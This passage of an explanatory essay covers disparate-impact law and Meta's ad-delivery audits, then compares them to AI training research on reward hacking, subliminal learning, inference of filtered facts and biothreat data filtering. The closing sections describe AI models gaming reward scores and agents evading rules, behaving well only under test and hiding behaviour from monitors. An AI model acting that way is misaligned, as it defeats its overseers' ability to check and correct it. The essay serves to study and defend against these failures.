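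Corpus and Koenecke tested budget splitting in the state agency's real Google Search ad campaign for people starting businesses. The agency could target the ads by gender because they were not for housing, jobs or credit.

The simplest split, with one campaign for men and one for women, would have excluded everyone whose gender Google doesn't know. One way to include them is to spend part of the budget on a campaign without gender targeting. In a hypothetical example, an untargeted campaign gets 500 impressions from men, 300 from women and 200 from people of unknown gender. Adding 200 impressions from a campaign aimed at women gives men and women 500 each and keeps the 200 from people of unknown gender.

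Corpus and Koenecke ran their own version in January and February 2025. It reduced the skew that came from ignoring gender and cost less than targeting every viewer by gender, so they describe it as a middle ground. Its success depends on Google's gender labels, and Google doesn't publish their accuracy. If Google mislabels many women as men, a campaign can look balanced in the agency's reports when it isn't.

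The agency could also choose its own baseline, which advertisers can't do under the VRS. It aimed to match the make-up of the state's population, whereas the VRS always uses the eligible audience as its baseline. Corpus and Koenecke point out that a public agency might instead want to reach more Spanish speakers, a group the VRS doesn't measure.

### After June 2026

The court's oversight of Meta was due to end on June 27, 2026. On its main page about the VRS, Meta has not said whether it would keep the system running after that date. Austin promised in his post to publish the reviewer's reports there "on an ongoing basis", but Meta last updated the post in December 2023.

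The Justice Department last updated its case page in January 2025. The page ends with Guidehouse's fifth report, which covers ads up to August 2024. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* also dates from January 2025. Neither page gives results for the last 22 months of the agreement.

Meta's rules for advertisers remained in place after the oversight ended. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive that tracks changes to companies' web pages, compared the June 28 and August 1, 2026 versions of Meta's help page on special ad categories and found slight changes to two sentences, with none added or removed. In September the page still covered housing, job and financial ads, according to a later ConductAtlas comparison.

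The rules on these pages govern what advertisers may choose, while the VRS works inside the auction and advertisers receive no report of its adjustments. Meta could weaken it or switch it off without changing the rules. An outsider could check for this by repeating the paired test. If ads with and without the housing label now reached equally skewed audiences, the correction would probably have stopped.

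## Whether the law looks at inputs or outcomes

Suppose a landlord opens an apartment ad to every adult in a city, and Facebook shows it mostly to white users. A court could apply an input test and ask whether Facebook's model used race or a close proxy for race. It could instead apply an outcome test and ask who saw the ad and whether Facebook can justify the disparity.

US law has tests for both inputs and outcomes. It forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. It can also forbid a neutral practice because of its unequal effects, which is called disparate impact. European law calls a similar idea indirect discrimination. The two tests conflict when a company accused of disparate impact replies that its model never used the trait.

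### The case for each test

If the law looks at inputs, a company can find out whether it is complying before it shows anyone an ad, because it already knows what its model's inputs are. A regulator can check by reading a list of those inputs. The company has less control over who sees the ad, which also depends on rival bids and on who is online.

In Inclusive Communities (2015), the US Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but required a "robust" causal link, so that defendants would not be held liable for disparities they did not create. The Court also warned that without safeguards, the threat of liability could lead to numerical quotas, according to a summary by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2019). A company that risks a lawsuit whenever two groups' results differ can protect itself by adjusting the results by race until they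 match. Someone who thinks race should play no part in such decisions has reason to object to both that adjustment and the original skew.

The best argument for an outcome test is that knowing a model's inputs doesn't tell you what it does with them. A woman who never hears about a trucking job loses the same opportunity whether the model used her gender or inferred its effect from nine pages she follows. Outsiders also can't see the inputs. The audits of Facebook's delivery all measured audiences, so if the law looked only at inputs, their results would be at most a reason to investigate.

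An outcome test doesn't have to demand equal results. HUD's 2013 rule on disparate impact has three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves that a practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

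In the apartment case, Meta could argue at the second step that landlords want their ads to reach people who will respond. The plaintiff could then point to Meta's own corrective system, which made audiences more balanced in an outside test but raised the cost of reaching people by about 12%. A court would have to decide whether that increase was acceptable, and Meta could not be sure beforehand how the court would rule.

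Numerical guidelines can reduce this uncertainty. US employment guidelines generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Rieke, Koepke and Janardan, *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact*, 2019). If the same measure applied to ads shown to a pool evenly divided between men and women, an audience would fail if it was more than about 56% men. An audience of 59% men would fail this test but meet the 10% limit in Meta's 2022 settlement. Rieke and colleagues stress that the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb and does not settle who is liable.

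### The 2019 housing proposal

In August 2019, HUD proposed to make disparate-impact claims harder to bring, and to add three defenses for companies that use algorithmic models. A defendant could defeat a claim by showing any one of the following:

1. None of the model's inputs is a substitute for a protected trait, and the model predicts risk or serves another valid objective.
2. The defendant uses a model that a recognized outside party built or maintains, and that party is the one responsible for it.
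3. A neutral third party has analyzed the model and found that it is statistically sound and that its inputs are not substitutes for a protected trait.

HUD argued that such models can extend credit to people lenders have underserved, and that disparate-impact cases about the models are complex enough to need extra guidance. It denied creating a special exemption, and said a successful defense would show that the model had not caused the disparity.

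*Treatment of models under HUD's proposed disparate impact rule* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2019) quotes the first defense as covering inputs that were "substitutes or close proxies for protected classes". HUD expected defendants to go through a model "piece-by-piece" and show that no factor could cause the disparity. In the earlier example of nine weak proxies, each page matched a person's group only 70% of the time. A company could defend every page separately, even though the nine together produced an audience that was 90% group A.

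Sapiezynski and colleagues called the approach flawed because inputs can combine in this way. Their audit of Facebook's audience-matching tool came close to testing the first defense, and most of the gender skew remained without the gender field. They also cite research in which people were good at judging whether an input was relevant or invaded privacy, but tended to misjudge its effect on the results. People reviewing a list of inputs would tend to make the same mistake.

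HUD's proposal let plaintiffs answer the first defense by showing that an input "is correlated with a protected class" despite the defendant's denial. If any correlation were enough, almost no model would qualify for the defense, because nearly all useful inputs correlate with race or gender to some degree. If only a strong correlation counted, the nine pages would pass. The proposal did not define a close proxy, and Rieke and colleagues doubted that experts could agree on a definition for courts to use.

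Rieke and colleagues, writing for the nonprofit Upturn, also gave examples of disparities that could not be found from a list of inputs. Credit files did not contain obvious substitutes for protected traits, but a Federal Reserve study found that the length of a person's credit history acted as a proxy for age. Facial recognition systems often worked better on white faces, even with no suspicious input to remove, because their training data contained more of them.

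Rieke and colleagues' most relevant example was Facebook, which HUD had accused of discrimination in delivering housing ads. They found it hard to see how HUD could win under its own proposal. They may have overstated how well the first defense would have protected Facebook in 2019. The government later alleged that the delivery system used people's sex and labels such as "African American (US)", which a court could easily have called a close proxy. The defense would have been more useful to Facebook after it removed such features from its delivery models.

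The second defense could have helped a landlord who relied on Facebook's system. HUD reasoned that suing the maker of a standard model, rather than one user, would fix the problem for the whole industry. Rieke and colleagues replied that the Fair Housing Act does not clearly cover every maker of such models, so victims might have nobody to sue. They added that landlords and lenders would have less reason to test the models they buy. The digital rights group EFF objected that any one of the defenses could end a case even if a model's results were blatantly discriminatory.

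### What became of the proposal

HUD left the algorithm defenses out of its final rule in September 2020. It called the proposed defense "unnecessarily broad" and expected the law on algorithms to develop further, according to CDIA's *HUD issues final rule on disparate impact* (2020). A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the final rule before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in March 2023.

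Federal policy changed direction again in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and required agencies to review their rules. Its stated reason is that the law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not outcomes".

In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate-impact rules, saying that they had created a "presumption of unlawful discrimination when any variance in outcomes exists". This is hard to reconcile with the 2013 rule, under which the plaintiff first has to prove that a practice caused the disparity and the defendant can then justify the practice. HUD argued more convincingly that its rules carry less weight in court since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, after which courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

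HUD does not appear to have finalized the deletion by early December 2026. Even if it does, people can still bring disparate-impact claims about housing, because Inclusive Communities based them on the Fair Housing Act, not HUD's rules. HUD says its proposal does not affect anyone's rights or obligations. Lehman's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026) explains that courts would decide these claims without guidance from the agency. The practical effect would be weaker enforcement, since a government that rejects disparate-impact liability is unlikely to sue over it.

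The change in credit has gone further. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule eliminating the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, from July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The CFPB concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate impact claims. The Act still bans disparate treatment, as KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability* notes. Inclusive Communities concerned housing law, so it does not settle whether the Act allows disparate impact claims. A civil rights group has filed the second lawsuit to overturn the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

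Other departments have made similar changes. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact parts of its rules under Title VI, which bars discrimination by recipients of federal funds (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

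These changes do not revive the 2019 defenses, but they leave federal agencies enforcing mainly the ban on disparate treatment. States can still apply their own laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which sued Facebook in 2018, reports that fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (NFHA, 2026).

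### Two European decisions on job ads

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly by gender when showing job ads to Facebook users in the Netherlands. Global Witness and the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought the complaint. According to their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute treated showing job ads as a service under Dutch equal-treatment law, which Meta had to provide without discrimination.

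The Institute held that Global Witness's research created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then failed to refute. The Institute did not need to know which inputs had caused the skew. Placing the burden on Meta matters because audits like Global Witness's cannot separate stereotypes in a model from differences in qualifications or interest. Meta has far more of the data needed to tell them apart, and under the Dutch approach it loses if it does not give a convincing explanation.

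The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralize it. Removing the gender field would not satisfy this duty if the stereotyping continued. However, the Institute's rulings are not legally binding.

In October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, also found that Facebook's delivery of job ads indirectly discriminated by sex. Its decision is not binding either, and Meta rejected it. Both equality bodies applied an outcome test to ad delivery, but a court could still reach a different conclusion.

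### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

A case in Washington, D.C. could produce a binding judgment. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization, sued Meta in February 2025. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta bases decisions about delivering higher education ads on race, disproportionately steering for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. The college-ad audit by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had found a similar pattern among voters in North Carolina.

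The claims use both legal tests. The Center alleges that Meta treats users differently because of race "or proxies" for it, and that the delivery algorithm has an unjustified disparate impact. It also brings a deception claim, alleging that Meta tells users it selects ads by relevance and value but doesn't tell them it steers ads partly by race. That claim could succeed even if no user was misled.

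Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Yvonne Williams refused in July 2025. Her reasoning, set out in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), covers three points that matter for other cases about ad delivery:

- **Equal service.** The Center had plausibly alleged that Facebook and Instagram are public accommodations under D.C. law, that delivering personalized ads is one of their services, and that Black users receive it on unequal terms.
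- **Disparate impact.** A plaintiff has to connect a disparity to a specific practice. The Center had done so by naming the delivery algorithm and alleging that it makes Black users more likely to see certain ads.
- **Immunity.** Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what other people publish. The judge held that it did not require dismissal, because the alleged harm came from Meta's steering of the ads and not from their content.

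At this stage the judge had to accept the Center's factual allegations as true, so she did not find that Meta had discriminated. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) states that the court held this was "archetypal" discrimination, but the judge used that word for what the Center alleged. She did not examine whether Meta could justify the disparity. Meta has already objected that the complaint does not give the number of Black users in the District who received such ads, and evidence from North Carolina will not fully answer that objection.

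Brody, who led the legal team that developed the case, also argues against the defense that ads simply match users' interests. He cites a 1950 Supreme Court decision on segregated railroad dining, in which the Court held that a railroad cannot justify refusing a passenger service by pointing out that "on the average, persons like him are served". By the same reasoning, a Black user who wants to hear about public colleges should not miss their ads because other Black users click on them less often.

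This is a good objection to judging individuals by group averages, but it also counts against Meta's corrective system, which can balance an audience without helping a woman whose browsing is unusual.

The case was still pending when Brody wrote in November 2025. The judge's refusal to dismiss it lets the claims proceed but does not bind other courts.

### The data needed to find and fix a disparity

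Checking whether an apartment ad reached fewer Black users requires knowing or estimating the race of the people who saw it. A company that obeys an input test by deleting race from its records loses the easiest way to check. HUD's 2019 proposal would have reinforced this by stating that its rules neither require nor encourage companies to collect data on protected traits, and that nobody should draw an adverse inference from missing data. HUD connected the statement to the Supreme Court's warning about racial quotas.

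Rieke and colleagues replied that the provision could discourage companies from testing their models. Banks, hospitals and employers routinely collect or infer race to find and correct disparities, and US law often requires them to do so. Mortgage lenders, for example, collect data on race under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The Federal Reserve twice considered letting lenders collect it for other loans, where they were generally not allowed to ask.

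Privacy law creates a similar difficulty. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits companies from processing data that reveals a person's race or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. It does not give gender or age the same special protection, so Meta could more easily meet the duty the Dutch Institute gave it to monitor gender skew than a similar duty for race. The prohibition has a good purpose because people can use records of race to discriminate, but auditors can also use those records to detect discrimination.

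Correcting a disparity raises a further problem, because the correction may itself use the trait. How much an input test would forbid depends on where it applies:

| Remedy | How it uses the trait | Under a ban on using the trait for individual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging predictions over the population | To fit the model, but not to score a particular person | Probably allowed |
| Separate cutoffs for each group | To decide which cutoff applies to a person | Forbidden |
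| Meta's Variance Reduction System | To count audiences, while a controller infers the trait's effect from behavior | Allowed, unless the ban covers close proxies |

The last row shows a problem with strengthening an input test by extending it to proxies. Meta's controller relies on proxies, so a ban on close proxies could forbid the correction. The ban could also miss the weak proxies that caused the skew.

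US constitutional law adds to the uncertainty. In Inclusive Communities, the Supreme Court said that remedies for disparate impact should use race-neutral means, and that racial targets might raise difficult constitutional questions. Meta's settlement set numerical limits on racial differences in ad audiences, but because Meta agreed to them, no court had to decide whether a judge could impose them.

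### What each test would have caught

The findings about Facebook lead to different conclusions depending on the test. The table's results for the input test assume that an investigator has full access to the models, which the auditors did not have.

| Finding | Input test | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers could exclude people by "ethnic affinity" | Caught, if the label counts as a close substitute for race | Caught, if the exclusions changed who saw real ads |
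| A list of men produced an audience over 95% male without the gender field | Probably missed, unless a remaining input such as profession counts as a close proxy | Disparity caught |
| Lumber job ads reached 90% men | Caught only if the delivery model used gender or a close proxy | Disparity caught |
| An ad for science careers reached more men, probably because women cost more to reach | Probably missed, since prices can cause this without any use of gender in the ad's own model | Disparity caught, but Meta could deny having caused it |
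| Ads for for-profit colleges reached a larger share of Black users | Unknown, because the audit could not identify the inputs | Disparity caught |

The outcome test does better in this table partly because the audits measured outcomes. Finding a disparity is also only the first step toward a ruling against the company. For the voter lists, Meta could argue that an advertiser who uploads a list of men has asked for a male audience. For the lumber ads, it could point to a difference in interest between men and women, and a court would have to decide whether more clicks justify showing a job to so few women.

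An input test can catch conduct that an outcome test misses. Suppose a model lowers every woman's score because she is a woman, but fewer advertisers are competing for women that week, so the ad still reaches as many women as men. An auditor who counted viewers would find no disparity.

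## The same problem in training AI models

Engineers who train language models also have to choose between controlling what goes into a system and checking what comes out. Training adjusts a model to raise a score. When engineers dislike one of the ways a model gets a high score, they can penalize that behavior or delete the data that teaches it. The rest of the score stays the same, so training tends to settle on the next-best way to raise it. The same thing happened when Facebook removed the gender field from its audience-matching tool.

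### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, named this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". His entry of that name on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, illustrates it with an imaginary AI that programmers built to make people happy.

At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from any plan that includes giving people heroin, and the AI switches to cocaine. When they penalize every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. When they penalize all drug-giving by machines, it decides to pay humans to give people the drugs.

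Suppose heroin would score 90, cocaine 88 and jokes 20. The penalty lowers heroin's score to −10, so cocaine becomes the best plan. Cocaine resembles heroin because it scores well for the same reason.

In the earlier example of nine weak proxies, the model could use the remaining pages as soon as the platform deleted one. In Yudkowsky's story, by contrast, some patches work for a while because the AI hasn't yet thought of an alternative. After one patch, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well until it becomes capable enough to consider altering people's brains. A fix that passes every test on today's model may therefore fail on a more capable one.

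Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur when a system searches for whatever meets some criterion, there are too many alternatives for anyone to list, and the designers cannot specify exactly what they want. A ban on the center square in tic-tac-toe works because anybody can check the other eight squares. Chess has too many positions to check, but a programmer can define checkmate exactly and so doesn't need an endless series of patches. Ad delivery meets all three conditions, the third because nobody has written down a complete definition of the right audience for a job ad.

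Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. This only helps if the items on the list are safe. The 2019 settlement's list for Facebook's matching tool, for example, included activity data that can reveal gender.

One commenter objected that nobody sensible would build a system that maximizes something minus a few improvised penalties, because that "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky replied that he expected advanced systems to end up maximizing something over a large set of options anyway. Researchers already subtract such penalties from the scores they use to train language models, so we can observe the effects.

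### Penalizing long answers

Developers cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they often learn one from people's choices. People compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give the better one a higher score. In the standard version, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, use, the scores s₁ and s₂ translate into a probability:

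P(answer 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 is 50%. If answer 1 leads by one point, it is 73%. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a learned objective, and nobody has decided exactly what it rewards.

Longer answers are often more complete, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. It can also learn to treat other surface features, such as lists, as signs of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen the answer with the list 65.5% of the time.

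To separate such features from quality, the researchers had a language model add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness to answers while changing as little else as possible. When people chose between the original and rewritten answers, they slightly disliked the added features on average, with a correlation of −0.12 between the features and their choices. For a strong reward model's choices, the correlation was +0.36.

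Engineers can't hide an answer's length from a reward model that reads the answer, so they usually correct the score instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the simplest correction:

corrected score = reward model's score − λ × (length in tokens / 100)

A token is a word or part of a word, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens longer than another must earn four more points from the reward model to match it. The researchers trained a small Meta language model with λ set to 0, 4 and 8, four times each:

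| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty had left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

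Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the pressure to earn a high score moved from length to confidence. This explanation is plausible, since reward models tend to score confident language higher. But a model can also shorten its answers by dropping phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", so the length penalty could have raised confidence even if the reward model did not score confident language higher. Answering too briefly may also have directly caused some of the lost accuracy.

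Penalizing length does not always increase other features that correlate with it. In the training experiment, a length penalty produced no significant increase in flattery, even though flattering replies were shorter in a separate test. For that test, Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

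Correcting a bias can also create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on right and wrong answers to school math problems. The right answers came in a concise version averaging 171 words and a padded version averaging 477. An older reward model favored padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to avoid this bias, penalized padding and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a long correct one.

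Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by removing a "length" direction from the reward model's internal representation, much as concept erasure removes a direction for gender. The same method worked for biases about uncertainty and the order of answers, but not for flattery or a preference for the writing style of particular language models. They suspect that the last two biases are too entangled with other features for one direction to capture.

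### Why a corrected reward model can pass its tests

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed collection of answers. The language model then learns to produce different answers, in which length, confidence and accuracy may be related differently.

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simple mathematical case. The original score is length + confidence + accuracy, each measured on a standard scale, and the correction removes length. In the test collection, the three features are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. But once the language model has trained on the corrected score, each of the other features differs from what it would have been under the original score by

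change = −(covariance with length) / β

Here β sets how strongly training holds the language model to its starting behavior. The covariance is positive if the starting model's longer answers tend to have more of the feature, and negative if they tend to have less. If its longer answers are more accurate, removing the reward for length also removes some of the pressure for accuracy, so accuracy falls. If its shorter answers are more confident, removing the reward raises confidence. The same correction can therefore help one language model and harm another, even with identical test results.

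The proof covers a simplified case, but the researchers also found the problem in practice. They tested a published method that adjusts each reward for the answer's length. Across all the questions in one collection, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, all four of the newer reward models now gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the adjustment.

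Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Twelve found better results in the trained language model but did not measure the other features needed to rule out substitution.

Newer methods try to correct several features at once. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates reward models for biases related to length, formatting, emoji, confidence and flattery. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that should affect the reward from those that should not, and reports less sensitivity to length and flattery than a standard reward model. These results are encouraging, but tests of specific features cannot rule out that a reward model now relies on an untested feature instead.

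### Facts that nobody stated

Another way to constrain a model is to delete information from its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could work out a missing fact from indirect evidence.

Researchers trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no training example used its real name. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers from Paris, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized.

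One distance places a city on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third can show which point is correct. The model had about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. When asked which cities the code names stood for, it gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the country and its food.

Like the nine weak proxies, the examples revealed the information only in combination. The model essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them, so the trained model had not simply reasoned from a list of distances in its prompt.

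Models in the same study also learned a coin's bias from individual flips and a function's definition from pairs of inputs and outputs. The results were unreliable for more complex patterns, and Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 could make the much harder inferences that would matter for safety. Their doubt is less reassuring now that models are far more capable. Even in that study, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them.

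### Traits that pass through a filter

Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger result in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Delete any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
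3. Train a "student" model on the remaining replies, without telling it anything about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student can become much more likely to name cats, even though nothing in its training data mentions them. Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student shared a base model, the starting point from which developers make different versions, but not when the models had started from different random settings. They argue that identical models respond to training in similar ways, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also becomes more like the teacher in other respects.

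Later work has qualified this condition. Although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must share a starting point, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between small models with different starting points. When the models shared a base model, 97% of students named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting settings and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

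A shared base model therefore made a large difference when students learned from lists of numbers, but it gave no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, which contains more information.

To investigate how numbers could carry a preference, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in one family of models but only 5–36% in another. A filter for words about animals cannot remove information contained in number frequencies.

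The effect also depends on small details of the experiment. In one test by Nief and colleagues, students mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without those instructions, compared with 9% before training. The researchers found no effect when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues found one in a different model.

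Other experiments extend the finding beyond numbers and animals. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained a student model on ordinary text paraphrased by a biased teacher. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred a tendency to hack in a simulated work environment, but whether the transfer succeeded depended on the exact setup.

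### Filtering dangerous biology

Filtering has worked much better for specialized knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each.

The stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list. This excluded about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A second version used a classifier in the final phase to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse than one trained on unfiltered data on questions about dangerous biology, but the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

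The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 training steps. The models showed substantial resistance to relearning it throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models could still answer questions about a relevant passage if the researchers put it in the prompt, so a model with access to a search engine might be able to look up and use the information it lacked. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and a passage in the prompt. The tests also measured the ability to cause harm only indirectly, through multiple-choice questions and similar exercises on relatively harmless biology.

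O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and someone with the equipment could easily continue longer. They think good training data may be harder to obtain, since the makers of the datasets and tests they used reported costs of more than $200,000.

### Why some removals work

As with the click model, removing an input works if the remaining data carry no information about it or if that information doesn't help raise the score.

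In the city experiment, neither condition held. The distances identified Paris, and knowing the city was Paris helped predict more distances. Subliminal learning is similar, since the teacher's numbers carried traces of its preference and training rewarded the student for imitating those numbers. With the length penalty, the other features of an answer were still visible to the reward model and could still affect the score.

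The biology filter probably came closer to satisfying both conditions. Facts about a particular virus appear in a small share of documents, and the filter also discarded many harmless documents on related subjects. The remaining text may have offered few clues to those facts and few places where knowing them would help predict the next word. Each hidden city, by contrast, had thousands of training examples about it. Nobody measured how much information about dangerous biology remained, so this explanation is an inference from the models' poor test results.

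The same reasoning may explain why filtering works less well for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic or harmful text did not consistently resist attempts to restore harmful behavior. They suspect filtering works better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies. A model can learn to be insulting from many kinds of text, but it can't easily infer the result of a specific laboratory experiment.

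### Following correlations and evading rules

These models could have produced the same results without any information that they had been restricted. In an earlier draft of his entry, preserved on the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky stresses that the AI in his story is "not secretly an evil genie". It has no hidden desire to give people drugs. It takes the next-best option once the programmers block its best one.

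Facebook's system was also passive. It followed correlations in its data and had no model of the settlement or the people enforcing it. Removing an input can therefore fail even when nothing in the system is trying to evade the rule.

A capable AI agent might deliberately circumvent the rule by predicting how its developers will enforce it and planning around them. Some of the methods in the advertising audits would then be less reliable, because an agent that recognized a test could behave well until the test was over. Facebook, by contrast, had no reason to deliver a researcher's test ad differently from a similar ad by an ordinary employer. An agent could also create new routes to its goal, such as paying somebody else to do what it is not allowed to do itself, whereas a click model can use only the correlations in its data.

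Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model can learn a fact from scattered evidence and use it without writing it down, so people who monitor its output may not notice. More generally, penalizing whatever a monitor detects can teach a model to hide a behavior rather than stop it.

### Lessons for training

Developers should test the outcome of a change, not just confirm that they made it. When Facebook removed the gender field, researchers had to compare the resulting audiences to discover how little this had changed. For a corrected reward model, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using it to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then examining those answers. For filtered data, O'Brien and colleagues set a good example by trying to restore the missing knowledge.

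The attribute should remain available for measurement even if the model is not allowed to use it. O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous biology from the training data but kept questions about it for testing. Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to track at least length, confidence and flattery, no matter which one they are trying to correct. None of the methods they reviewed had measured confidence in the trained language model's answers, so none could have detected the change they found in their own experiment.

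Where possible, developers should also change what the score rewards. A length penalty does this crudely, because it penalizes useful words and padding alike. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained reward models on new examples in which the padded, flattering or vague answer was rejected. The models' disagreement with human choices fell only partly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, but their overall performance on a standard test did not decline. Meta's corrective system for housing ads likewise made the balance of the audience affect the auction.

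Finally, developers should check whether a system can do well on their metric without doing what they want, as Meta could have done under the settlement by leaving the largest ads uncorrected. O'Brien and colleagues found such a weakness in their biology test. Each question had four answers, so guessing at random would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. Otherwise, they might have mistaken a model's skill at guessing for biology knowledge that their filter had failed to remove.
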